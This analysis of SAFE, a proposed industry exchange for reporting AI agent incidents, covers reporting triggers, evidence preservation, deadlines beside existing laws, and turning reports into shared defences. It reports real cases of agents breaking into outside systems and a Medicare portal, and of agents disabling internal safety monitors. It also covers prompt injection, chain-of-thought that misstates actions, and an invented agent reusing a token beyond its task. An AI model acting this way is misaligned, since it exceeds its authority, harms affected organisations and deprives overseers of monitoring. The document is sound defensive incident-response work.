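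The incident is, however, a near miss under almost any definition. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It would be strange if one of the year's most alarming cases of agent behaviour entered SAFE only through its least defined rule. AISI might not have to report it at all, because the draft would admit government agencies as observers and the reporting duties apply to members.

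In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Such an event falls outside the main triggers. All the reported triggers except continued probing require an effect on a third party or its data, and an agent that switches off an internal monitor is not probing anyone's production system. The event might count as a near miss if SAFE accepts that an unmonitored agent could have gone on to harm somebody. SiliconANGLE lists agent misbehaviour separately from security incidents among the things organisations could share, which suggests that SAFE would at least accept a voluntary report. There is a strong case for making such reports compulsory, because monitoring would reveal the other reportable events.

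In the third case, an outsider uses an agent to attack a member, and it is unclear whether the access trigger applies. Read literally, it might, because an AI system has entered the system of an organisation that did not authorise it. But "third party" makes most sense as somebody other than the member filing the report, and here that member is the victim, since the attacker will not report. If the attacker takes data belonging to the member's customers, the confidential-data trigger gives a much clearer basis for a report. The final text should settle whether a report is required otherwise, especially as Hugging Face, one of the drafters, was in this position before it learned that the intruding agent was OpenAI's.

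The case is clearer if an outsider planted instructions that tricked a member's own agent into breaking into another company. The member would have to report it because it is the operator and the access was unauthorised, even if neither it nor its agent meant any harm.

### The evidence to preserve

After a reportable event, members would have to preserve the records needed to work out what happened. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories in the draft and names six: prompts, execution traces, tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals. The other three appear to be configurations and versions, artefacts, and a timeline. Axios also mentions credentials.

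| Evidence | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The task and limits that the operator gave the agent, including any mistakes in them |
| Traces | The sequence of the agent's outputs and the information it had before each action |
| Tool calls | The exact commands the agent issued and the systems it aimed them at |
| Identities | Which agent, account or person carried out each action |
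| Permissions and credentials | Whether the agent used access it already had or acquired more, and which keys to cancel |
| Human approvals | Whether a person agreed to an action, and what that person knew at the time |
| Configurations and versions | Which model, filters and network settings were in place, so that others can repeat the test |
| Artefacts | The files, code, messages and accounts the agent left behind, which someone may need to remove |
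| Timeline | When the agent acted, when the operator became suspicious and when it stopped the agent |

AISI's investigation shows why one or two of these kinds of evidence would not be enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. An investigator with only those prompts might have blamed the mistake for all of the agent's behavior, but the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. The open internet connection, recorded in the configuration, is another part of the explanation. Records of identity matter because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Without a way to tell the agents apart, their work would look like one long attack by a single agent.

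According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing AI incident databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes. Because contributions are voluntary, these databases usually lack sensitive items such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. SAFE's confidentiality might persuade companies to share more, but joining would also be voluntary.

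Investigators should also treat a written chain of thought with caution, because it may not show the real cause of what the model did next. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Tool calls are better evidence of what the model did. If the chain of thought describes a harmless exercise but the tool calls show an attack on a live server, investigators should believe the tool calls.

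### The harness as a flight recorder

Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the harness to a flight recorder because, as he told Axios, it "has visibility into everything the agent is doing". He thinks security experts could choose better safeguards for the whole industry if they could examine these recordings after an accident. He is right about where to collect evidence, because nearly everything in the table either passes through the harness or is part of its settings.

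The comparison combines two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA's reporting system relies on written accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, while flight recorders are mainly for official accident investigators. SAFE would ask for both accounts and recordings, making it more demanding than the NASA system it is modeled on.

Uber's system, ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), is the best evidence that recording on this scale is practical. It reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through the reasoning and tool calls to the outcome. NVIDIA reports that ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 endpoints (devices such as employees' laptops). ADR runs an efficient first check for threats, then looks more deeply into the cases most likely to be real. Uber has released key parts of the system as open source, so other members could build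 on them.

ADR shows that a large company with skilled engineers can record its own agents during ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that a small company could do the same, or that a laboratory could record agents during experimental tests, where July's worst failures happened. The published figures also don't include how long Uber keeps its records or how many incidents the first check misses.

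The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and regulators specify what they must capture. But the operator of an AI agent chooses what its harness records and can usually change or delete the records. The harness may also miss some activity. For example, when an agent starts a program on another machine, the harness records the command but not necessarily what the program does afterwards. An agent that can tamper with monitoring could also leave a gap in the recording when investigators most need it.

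Complete records are of little use if nobody reads them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched around 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed. Anthropic ran a much larger search after overlooking a break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access still left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

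Agents are also non-deterministic, so the same model with the same instructions can behave differently each time. Investigators can't learn much from a single recording about how likely a failure is to happen again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is only a rough estimate, since some agents were building on what earlier ones had left behind. Investigators need to repeat a test many times, with the exact model and settings, to learn how often a failure occurs. But if a bank uses a commercial model, the supplier may have already replaced the version involved.

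The recordings are also sensitive, because a trace can contain a customer's medical question, an employee's private message or a working password. Keeping such material is easier to accept than sending it to an exchange, and members will also worry about its use in lawsuits. Nvidia offers software for anonymising data, but heavy redaction can destroy the evidence. If an operator blacks out every password, an analyst can no longer tell that the agent used the same one to enter two companies. Replacing each password with its own consistent label would preserve that connection without revealing the password.

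### Events that leave no record

The reporting triggers depend on what an agent did, so a member that learned of a break-in from the victim would have to report it even if its own logs were empty. TinyFish therefore goes too far when it objects that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents exist, and that an event that leaves none of the listed records becomes "institutionally invisible". Some of the best-known cases came to light without records from a harness. AISI's first warning was unusual network traffic, and Hugging Face detected its intruder from its own servers.

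In practice, though, the objection is a strong one. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only because it had kept transcripts it could search. If it had deleted them, probably no one would have reported the break-ins. Companies that keep good records would also file more and better reports, so they could look more dangerous than companies that keep few records.

The wording of the duty makes this worse. As Axios and TinyFish describe it, members must preserve evidence from an incident, so a member that recorded almost nothing could still comply. SAFE could close much of this gap by setting a minimum standard for what members record before an incident, and by treating missing logs as a control failure that must itself be reported. It should also accept incomplete reports from victims and hosting companies, who may hold the only evidence that an operator's agent was on their systems.

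## The reporting timetable and the legal deadlines beside it

A SAFE member with a reportable incident would have to meet five deadlines over about three months. It would notify the organisation its agent had reached, then any customers whose data was exposed, then SAFE, and later the public, and finally report on its repairs. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive described the deadlines when the draft came out, and TinyFish gives the same figures.

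### The five steps

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to trace late parcels. While looking for one, the agent finds an old password in a shared document and logs in to a delivery firm's live database. It copies the names and addresses of 800 people into a folder that anyone with the link can open. An engineer at the retailer notices at 3 p.m. on Thursday 16 July 2026. SAFE did not exist then, but if it had, and if the clock had started when the engineer noticed, the retailer's timetable would have looked like this:

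| Deadline | Recipient | Purpose | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The affected organisation, here the delivery firm | To let it cancel the password and search its own logs | 16 July, if someone answers the phone |
| 72 hours | Customers with exposed data | To let them guard against fraud and other misuse | Sunday 19 July, 3 p.m. |
| Four business days | SAFE, in confidence | To let its analysts compare the incident with others | Wednesday 22 July |
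| 30 days | The public, when appropriate | To set out the preliminary facts | Saturday 15 August |
| 90 days | Not specified in press accounts | To report what the retailer has fixed | Wednesday 14 October |

Warning the affected organisation is the most urgent step, and the only one without a fixed time limit. A member may be able to phone within minutes, so a limit could encourage it to wait. But without one, it is hard to say when a member is late. Anthropic's July cases show roughly how quickly a willing company can act. It had found three break-ins by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. That is fairly quick, although a stolen password could have kept working all weekend.

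The 72-hour notice would apply to a "credible [data] exposure", according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the retailer would probably have to give notice even without proof that a stranger had opened the folder. It's less clear whose customers the rule covers. Many of the 800 people may have bought from other shops, and the retailer may have no way to contact them. It would make sense for the retailer to give the delivery firm the list and have the firm write to them, but the final text should say who is responsible.

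Four business days is enough to establish roughly what an agent did, but often not why it did it. Axios calls this report "initial", which suggests that members could correct it. The draft would need to say whose business days count. Monday 20 July was a public holiday in Japan, so a Japanese company might claim an extra day.

The two later deadlines, at 30 and 90 days, look realistic. AISI published its first report on the Mythos 5 incident a week after it stopped the tests, and its detailed study 87 days after. A well-staffed investigation can evidently produce useful facts within 30 days but may need most of the 90 days to explain them.

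Some summaries of the draft also list a customer advisory within 14 days and weekly updates that security software can read. Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish mention neither step, so both are unconfirmed.

### When the clock starts and what can delay a report

None of those three accounts specifies when the reporting period starts. It could start with the event itself, with the operator's first suspicion, or when the operator is sure. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI first asked on 16 July whether the breach affected it, but did not recognise the incident as its own until 20 July. A deadline of four business days would fall on 22 July if counted from the first date and on 24 July if counted from the second.

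A gap of two days hardly matters here, and OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July anyway, but the gap could be much longer at a company that investigates slowly. If the clock started only when an operator was certain, the operator could delay the deadline by delaying its investigation. Starting the clock at the event would be worse, because an operator could miss every deadline before learning that anything had happened. It would probably be fairest to start it when the operator has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident meets one of SAFE's triggers. The operator could then file a short report and withdraw it if the suspicion proved wrong.

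Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 30-day public report would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". An exception makes sense because publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and the police may ask a company to keep quiet while they look for a suspect. But almost every serious incident involves lawyers and an investigation, so a member that wanted to delay its report could nearly always cite one of these constraints.

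SAFE could limit this by requiring the member to give the exchange a reason for the delay and a date for reviewing it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is stricter about cyber incidents. It lets a listed company delay disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety only if the US attorney general agrees in writing. SAFE has no equivalent official, but its staff could at least challenge a weak reason.

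The exception reportedly covers only publication. It should stay that way, because an affected organisation can act on a warning long before anyone is ready to publish.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how long a warning can take. SAFE did not apply, because the breach happened almost seven weeks before the alliance published the draft, so the timetable is used here only for comparison.

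The best record of the delay is a set of almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on these documents. It reports that an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

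OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of agent test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

OpenAI explained in the email that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it sent the email to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

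Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email during a daily inbox check at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the team began checking whether the reported vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday 15 September it confirmed it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day.

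News of the breach also spread slowly within the government. Information Age found that it reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI's response.

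The delay between the breach and OpenAI's email was 83 days in both American and Australian time. The usual figure of 84 days seems to combine the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days to find and document the breach, and the remaining 29 to tell the agency.

SAFE's deadlines could have shortened only the second part, because nobody had noticed the incident during the first 54 days. If OpenAI had been a member of a working SAFE, and the clock had started on 12 August, its confidential report would have been due on 18 August and its preliminary public report on 11 September, coincidentally the day Services Australia first noticed the email. The 72-hour customer notice probably wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI found no sign that personal data had been exposed.

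According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised and offered to help Australia develop practical ways to identify and disclose incidents like this one.

An informal route was already available. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, describes developers voluntarily briefing governments on preliminary findings. OpenAI also had an opportunity to do this in person. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

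The form of the warning also caused trouble. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for vulnerability reports, and the agency's staff spent their first working days checking whether the flaw existed, although an agent had used it almost three months earlier. A good SAFE notice would first state that an agent had been inside the recipient's systems, and when. The sender should also keep trying until a named person confirms receipt, because otherwise a member could meet its first deadline by emailing an inbox that nobody had opened.

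### Legal duties in December 2026

SAFE's deadlines would bind members by agreement and would not replace any legal duty. The Linux Foundation says the scheme would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. A member that had to report an incident to both SAFE and a regulator would need to do so separately, because a confidential report to SAFE would not by itself count as notifying the regulator, or vice versa.

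Several laws could apply to the same incident. The SEC's rule protects investors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require companies in sectors such as energy and transport to report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and the AI Act covers serious incidents involving AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

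| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | A listed company decides that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors | The SEC and the public | Four business days after that decision |
| CIRCIA | A covered company reasonably believes that it has had a substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data-protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority, where feasible; without undue delay for the people |
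| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product or a severe incident affecting its security | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, with a final report later |
| AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
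| SB 53 | A frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | A large developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | A state office in New York | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Regulators have been revising several of these rules, so a company with an incident should check the current official text, especially for CIRCIA. Its 72-hour reporting duty depends on a final rule that CISA had postponed to 2026. The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, with a general limit of 15 days, but the EU has postponed the main duties for those systems.

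SAFE's deadlines of four business days and 72 hours appear to be borrowed from these laws. They are therefore familiar to compliance staff, but could also mislead those staff, because deadlines of the same length can fall on different dates. Suppose the retailer in the example is listed in the US and decides on Friday 24 July that its incident is material. Its SEC filing would be due on Thursday 30 July, eight days after its report to SAFE, even though both deadlines are four business days.

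An early warning can also start a legal deadline for its recipient. If the delivery firm is Dutch and responsible for the addresses under the GDPR, its 72 hours would begin once it was reasonably certain of the breach, perhaps within hours of the retailer's call. The firm would depend on the retailer for most of the facts it had to give the authority, so the warning needs to include enough detail for the firm to file its own report.

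The legal duties have not made SAFE redundant so far. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from independent researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's threshold, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

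### Several reports or one common record

After a serious incident, a member might have to write to an affected company, its customers, SAFE and two or three regulators in the same week. Much of this work would fall on the people trying to stop the agent and repair the damage. The reports would also need different information, since an investor wants to know the cost, a data-protection authority wants to know whose data leaked, and SAFE would want to know which safeguard failed. Early reports are often wrong, as Anthropic's later corrections show, and each extra version is another document that may need correcting.

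Regulators have already recognised the burden of overlapping reporting duties. Under CIRCIA, a company may not have to file a report if it has given substantially similar information to another federal agency and the agencies have an agreement to share it. A report to SAFE would not qualify, because SAFE would not be a federal agency. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which companies could meet several EU reporting duties.

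The argument for also reporting to SAFE is that it could compare incidents that no single regulator would see together. A California office has little reason to collect reports about a bank's agent in Germany. None of the laws in the table sets out a list of agent records like SAFE's. If three companies lost control of agents through the same mistake in a popular harness, each might report to a different authority, and none would see the pattern.

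A separate report to SAFE is worth filing if it is short. A member could keep one factual record, with the timeline and the evidence it already has to preserve, and draw every report from it. SAFE could accept a copy of a regulator's form with the technical details attached, and publish its own format so that regulators could adopt parts of it. Requiring members to complete a long form unique to SAFE would be much harder to justify, especially within four business days. Keeping a common record also creates a legal risk, because it could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

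### Missing a deadline

The published accounts of the draft mention no penalty for a late report, and the Linux Foundation says SAFE would focus on shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. A late member would probably face questions from SAFE's staff and some embarrassment. A future membership agreement could presumably allow SAFE to suspend a member, but nobody has published one. By contrast, a company that fails to report a personal-data breach under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer.

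Fines would be difficult for SAFE to copy even if its members wanted them. The exchange would usually learn of an incident from the member's own report, so a penalty for lateness would fall on companies that eventually came forward and miss those that stayed silent. SAFE would do better to accept late reports with an explanation, and to expel only members that knew about an incident and said nothing until someone else revealed it. It could also publish how long members typically take to complete each step, without naming them. If members typically took 29 days to warn an affected organisation, outsiders would know that "as soon as possible" should be replaced with a fixed deadline.

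## How reports would become shared defences

SAFE would have to turn one company's report of a failure into something other companies could install, run or follow. The Linux Foundation only outlines how SAFE would get from confidential reports to published recommendations, so an invented incident helps to show what the work would involve.

An accounting firm uses an agent to collect invoices from a client's online drive. The job only requires permission to read one folder, but an employee gives the agent a token (a digital key that works without a password) that never expires and can read and change every folder. The harness saves the token in a memory file. A week later, another employee asks the agent to find a missing tax form. The agent uses the saved token to open the client's payroll folder and copies 60 salary records into the firm's working papers. The client's administrator notices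 the downloads and phones the firm.

### From intake to recommendation

When the firm's report arrived, SAFE's staff would need to check that it was genuine, that the client knew what the agent had taken, and that the attached files didn't contain a working token. They would also need to separate the names from the facts before many people read it. TinyFish says the draft lists this de-identification as a design principle, which nobody has implemented yet.

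The review would cover the seven parts of an AI system that the Linux Foundation lists. With the operator's instructions added as an eighth, the reviewers might find the following:

| Part of the system | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Model | It used a saved token for a task that had nothing to do with the original one |
| Instructions | Neither employee said which folders were off limits |
| Safeguards | Nothing checked for personal data before the agent copied a file |
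| Tools | The file tool would open any folder that the token could |
| Runtime environment | The memory file survived from one task to the next |
| Monitoring | The firm logged the downloads but had set up no alert |
| Human operations | The employee chose full access because a narrower token needed the client's approval |
| Supply chain | The harness came with token-saving switched on |

A broad review makes it harder to blame everything on the model. A more careful model might have left the payroll folder alone, but the token would still have opened it for the next agent or a thief. The drawback is that almost any incident will produce a list as long as these eight causes, and the list alone doesn't amount to a recommendation. The reviewers would also have to ask which single change would most reliably have prevented the harm. In this case, it is limiting the token to the invoice folder,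 which would have protected the payroll folder whatever the model did.

They would then compare the incident with others. If five more companies had lost control of saved tokens in the same harness, the supplier's default setting would look like a bigger problem than one employee's choice. But SAFE couldn't tell from the number of reports alone which harness was the most dangerous. If 12 reports involved harness A and three involved harness B, but A had ten times as many users, A would have fewer reports per user. Users of A may also be better at noticing incidents. SAFE could still advise everyone to switch off token-saving, since a few cases are enough to make the mechanism clear, but it should be cautious about publishing rankings.

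Some summaries of the draft also say that an affected organisation could correct facts in SAFE's findings but not veto them. Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and the Linux Foundation don't mention this rule, so it is unconfirmed, but it would be sensible. In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina similarly recommends that the organisation involved in an incident be able to correct errors and point out concrete risks, but not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. In the example, the client might know that the agent had opened 90 records, not 60. The accounting firm and the harness supplier should have the same right, because a finding could damage their business too.

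### Why an agent's failure may have no CVE number

The software industry already has a good way to publicise product flaws. Each flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, and the maker releases a patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-7261*, a typical entry, describes a memory error in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. It lists the affected versions, including every release of PHP 8.4 before 8.4.21. An administrator running 8.4.20 can therefore see that the server may be vulnerable and which version to install.

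Software can do much of this work without a human reader. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6491* (2025), a record of another PHP flaw, is structured data that a scanner can compare with the software on thousands of machines. The PHP project reserved the number on 22 June 2025 and published the record three weeks later, so the people handling the flaw had a common name for it before the public knew about it. The record also comes with a regularly updated estimate of the chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days, which was about 1.1% in November 2026.

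An agent's behaviour is harder to describe in this way. The accounting firm's agent consists of a model, instructions, a harness, a memory file and a token, and the same model might behave well at another company. Even at the accounting firm, it might leave the payroll folder alone 19 times out of 20. There may be no version number that separates safe agents from unsafe ones, and retraining the model could make the behaviour rarer without ending it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that many failures of this kind leave defenders with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

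Krell is right about the model's decision to reuse the token, but most of the other findings in the table are ordinary security problems. Security teams have dealt with excessive permissions and badly stored passwords for decades, and the Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion to CVE that catalogues types of flaw, has entries for both. If the harness supplier accepted that saving tokens by default was a flaw, it could probably get a CVE number and release a patch. The employee's choice of token would not qualify for a CVE number, because those are for flaws in products and this was a mistake in using one, but the firm could fix it in a few minutes.

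Red Hat supports this more optimistic view, arguing that harnesses, sandboxes and the applications around a model are all software engineering. Even a flaw that works through a model's behaviour can have a CVE number. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by emailing hidden instructions. Customers could use the number to refer to the flaw, but they had no patch to install because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

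In a talk summary that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity says it is equally wrong to treat AI as ordinary IT and to start again from nothing. He thinks the usual stages of incident response still apply, but that agents complicate each one in a specific way. Some warning signs now appear in the model's reasoning. Containing an agent means limiting what it has authority to do, since cutting off part of a network may not stop it. Recovery has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system as well as repaired software. Investigators can't reproduce an event unless somebody recorded the necessary conditions beforehand.

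This fits the invented incident better than Krell's account does. SAFE would add most when a model's behaviour combines with an ordinary flaw, because the CVE system would record at most the flaw, not the behaviour that made it dangerous.

### What the five outputs would contain

The Linux Foundation says SAFE could, "where appropriate", publish reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules, reference configurations and incident response guidance. The accounting firm's case could lead to all five, and alliance members already have tools that would help.

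**A reusable test.** The test would set up a dummy drive with an invoice folder and a payroll folder of invented salaries. It would give the agent the invoice job and then, in a later session, ask it for a tax form that doesn't exist. The agent would fail if it opened the payroll folder. Microsoft's RAMPART, which NVIDIA lists among members' contributions, turns real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes.

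One run would prove very little. An agent that misuses the token in one run out of 20, on average, has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing 20 independent runs. A company would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It should therefore also test the barrier itself, by requesting the payroll folder with the agent's token and checking that the drive refuses. That result doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so a few runs are enough.

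**A machine-readable policy.** This is a rule that software can enforce without a person interpreting it. In Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for deciding who may do what, it could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoice-collector",
    action == Action::"readFile",
    resource in Folder::"client-invoices"
)
when { context.tokenAgeMinutes <= 60 };
```

The rule lets one agent read files in one folder with a token no more than an hour old. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so the policy doesn't need to mention payroll. Other companies would have to substitute their own agents and folders. The policy works only if every request passes through software that checks it. An agent holding the original token could bypass a check in the firm's harness by contacting the client's drive directly.

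**A detection rule.** The firm's monitoring could compare each file request with the task for which an employee issued the token, and raise an alarm when they don't match. This requires task numbers in the logs, which many companies probably don't record. The client could use a cruder rule, such as raising an alarm whenever a supplier's account opens a folder for the first time. That rule would have caught the agent immediately, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the supplier began a legitimate new job.

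A **reference configuration** is a set of recommended settings that a company can copy. Tokens would be read-only, cover one folder and expire after an hour, and the harness would keep secrets out of its memory files. Better still, a separate program would hold the token and make requests for the agent, so the model would never have the token to reuse. Much of this already exists. Palo Alto Networks has contributed open-source tools for handling secrets in agents' work, and Okta is developing examples of secure connections between agents and business applications.

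**Response guidance.** The first instruction would be to cancel the token. Stopping the agent first, as many people instinctively would, leaves a working token in the memory file for any other agent that reads it. The firm would then save a copy of the memory file as evidence, use the client's logs to list every file the agent had opened, and search its other agents for the same token. Finally, it would delete the copied salaries and confirm the deletion to the client.

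A small business would probably benefit most from the reference configuration, because it could apply the settings without running its own tests or having staff available to answer alarms. The reusable test would be more valuable to model developers and harness suppliers, whose products reach many customers. SAFE would also need to maintain whatever it published. A safe configuration could become useless within months if a supplier renamed a setting, and none of the published accounts of the draft explains who would keep the catalogue up to date.

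### What existing data formats can carry

SAFE could use existing standards for some of the information it shares. Security teams already exchange threat intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which describes attackers, malicious software, signs of an attack and the links between them in a machine-readable form. TAXII is a companion standard for sending that information between computers. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a STIX file could have listed the internet addresses the intruder used. Other hosting companies could have fetched the file through TAXII and searched their own logs within minutes.

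STIX is less suitable for the accounting firm's incident because there was no attacker. The suspicious address belongs to the client's own accountant, and blocking it would also stop the invoices. The current version, STIX 2.1, has only placeholder entries for incidents and recommended actions. The incident entry holds little more than a name and a description, and the recommended action entry has no standard way to include an automated response. Organisations can add their own fields for prompts, permissions or failed safeguards, but the recipients' software has to be able to interpret them.

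MITRE ATLAS, by contrast, is a public catalogue of the methods people use to attack AI systems, with real cases and suggested defences. It gives investigators common names for those methods. If a criminal had hidden an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to open the payroll folder, the ATLAS name for that would be prompt injection. ATLAS is much less useful when nobody attacked the agent, because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems. In many of the incidents that led to SAFE, the AI system was the intruder.

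None of the published accounts of the draft mentions STIX, TAXII, ATLAS or any other data format. The Linux Foundation promises machine-readable policies but doesn't specify a language for them. Accascina suggests that the public institutions he wants involved offer to align SAFE's categories with their own.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) offers another possible model. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a centre to send each report to everyone it affects. The paper notes that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, although other companies' products may have the same flaw. The proposed form is for outside researchers, who would rarely have an operator's internal logs, so SAFE's form would need more fields. But SAFE would face the same delivery problem, because a warning about the harness in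 the example should reach its supplier and every company that uses it, including those that have never heard of SAFE.

The easiest approach would be to use existing formats wherever they fit. SAFE could record traces of an attack in STIX, identify software flaws by their CVE numbers and use ATLAS's names for attack methods. It would then need a new format only for what these leave out, mainly the agent's task, the access it had, the safeguard that failed and how often the failure recurs when someone repeats the test.

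### Publishing lessons without exposing people

TinyFish reports that SAFE would publish findings with the identities removed. That takes more than deleting names, because serious agent incidents are still rare. A finding about an agent that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into a company hosting AI models could only be about OpenAI and Hugging Face, even with both names removed.

Less famous cases would have the same problem. Suppose that SAFE received 200 reports in its first year and published the month, the operator's industry and the model's developer for each one. With 12 months, six industries and five developers, there would be 360 combinations. If the reports were spread across them at random, about 57% would have a combination that no other report shared. A former employee, a customer or a journalist who knew roughly what had happened could often find the right entry.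 Giving the quarter instead of the month would cut the share to about 19%. Leaving out the developer as well would bring it close to zero, but the developer's name may be what other customers most need to know.

Anyone could identify the member behind an anonymous SAFE finding by matching it with that member's own 30-day public report on the same events. Removing identities would therefore matter most for near misses and for incidents that operators had a good reason not to publish. Combining several incidents into one finding would protect those operators better than editing each report, but some detail would be lost.

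Details can also help attackers. A criminal looking for agents to exploit could use the same test that a company uses to check whether its agents can be made to misuse a token. The usual answer is to wait until the supplier has fixed the problem before publishing the details, but that works only if everyone who knows them keeps them secret.

The emergency fixes to PHP in October 2026 show how fragile that arrangement is. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two critical flaws became public one day before their planned disclosure. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. The leak cannot explain the first attempts, so the attackers had evidently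 either learned of the flaws while they were still supposed to be secret or found them independently.

SAFE would face the same risk of leaks with less protection. PHP's developers had patches almost ready when the news got out, but if a report about a model's behaviour leaked from SAFE, there might be no patch for months. The exchange would also be holding many such reports at once. This is a good reason to limit who can read raw reports and to delete working credentials on arrival. Some lessons should still be shared, because the early attacks on PHP show that secrecy may leave defenders unaware of a flaw that attackers already know about.

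Accascina proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default. SAFE could make narrow exceptions, but it would have to document them, open them to review and limit them in time. He takes the default from NASA's aviation system, which keeps individual reports confidential but opens its database and its CALLBACK safety bulletins to every pilot. He worries that companies will otherwise treat embarrassment or commercial inconvenience as a danger to the public. He also argues that restricting lessons to members would eventually hurt the members, because non-members also build AI systems and would keep repeating mistakes that could affect everyone.

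His default would be easy to apply in the accounting firm's case. SAFE could publish the reference configuration and the response guidance at once, because advice to use narrow, short-lived tokens gives an attacker nothing new. It could withhold the name of the harness and the exact test until the supplier had changed the default setting, up to a limit of perhaps 90 days. If the supplier had not changed it by then, SAFE would publish both, since companies using the harness could switch off token-saving themselves.

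A fixed limit is harder to defend for a model behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent, because publishing the exact instructions that trigger it could still do harm on day 91. In such a case, SAFE could renew the exception after a fresh review, while still telling the public that the behaviour exists, which kinds of agent are at risk and what access to take away from them.

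## Confidentiality, legal exposure and the incentive to report

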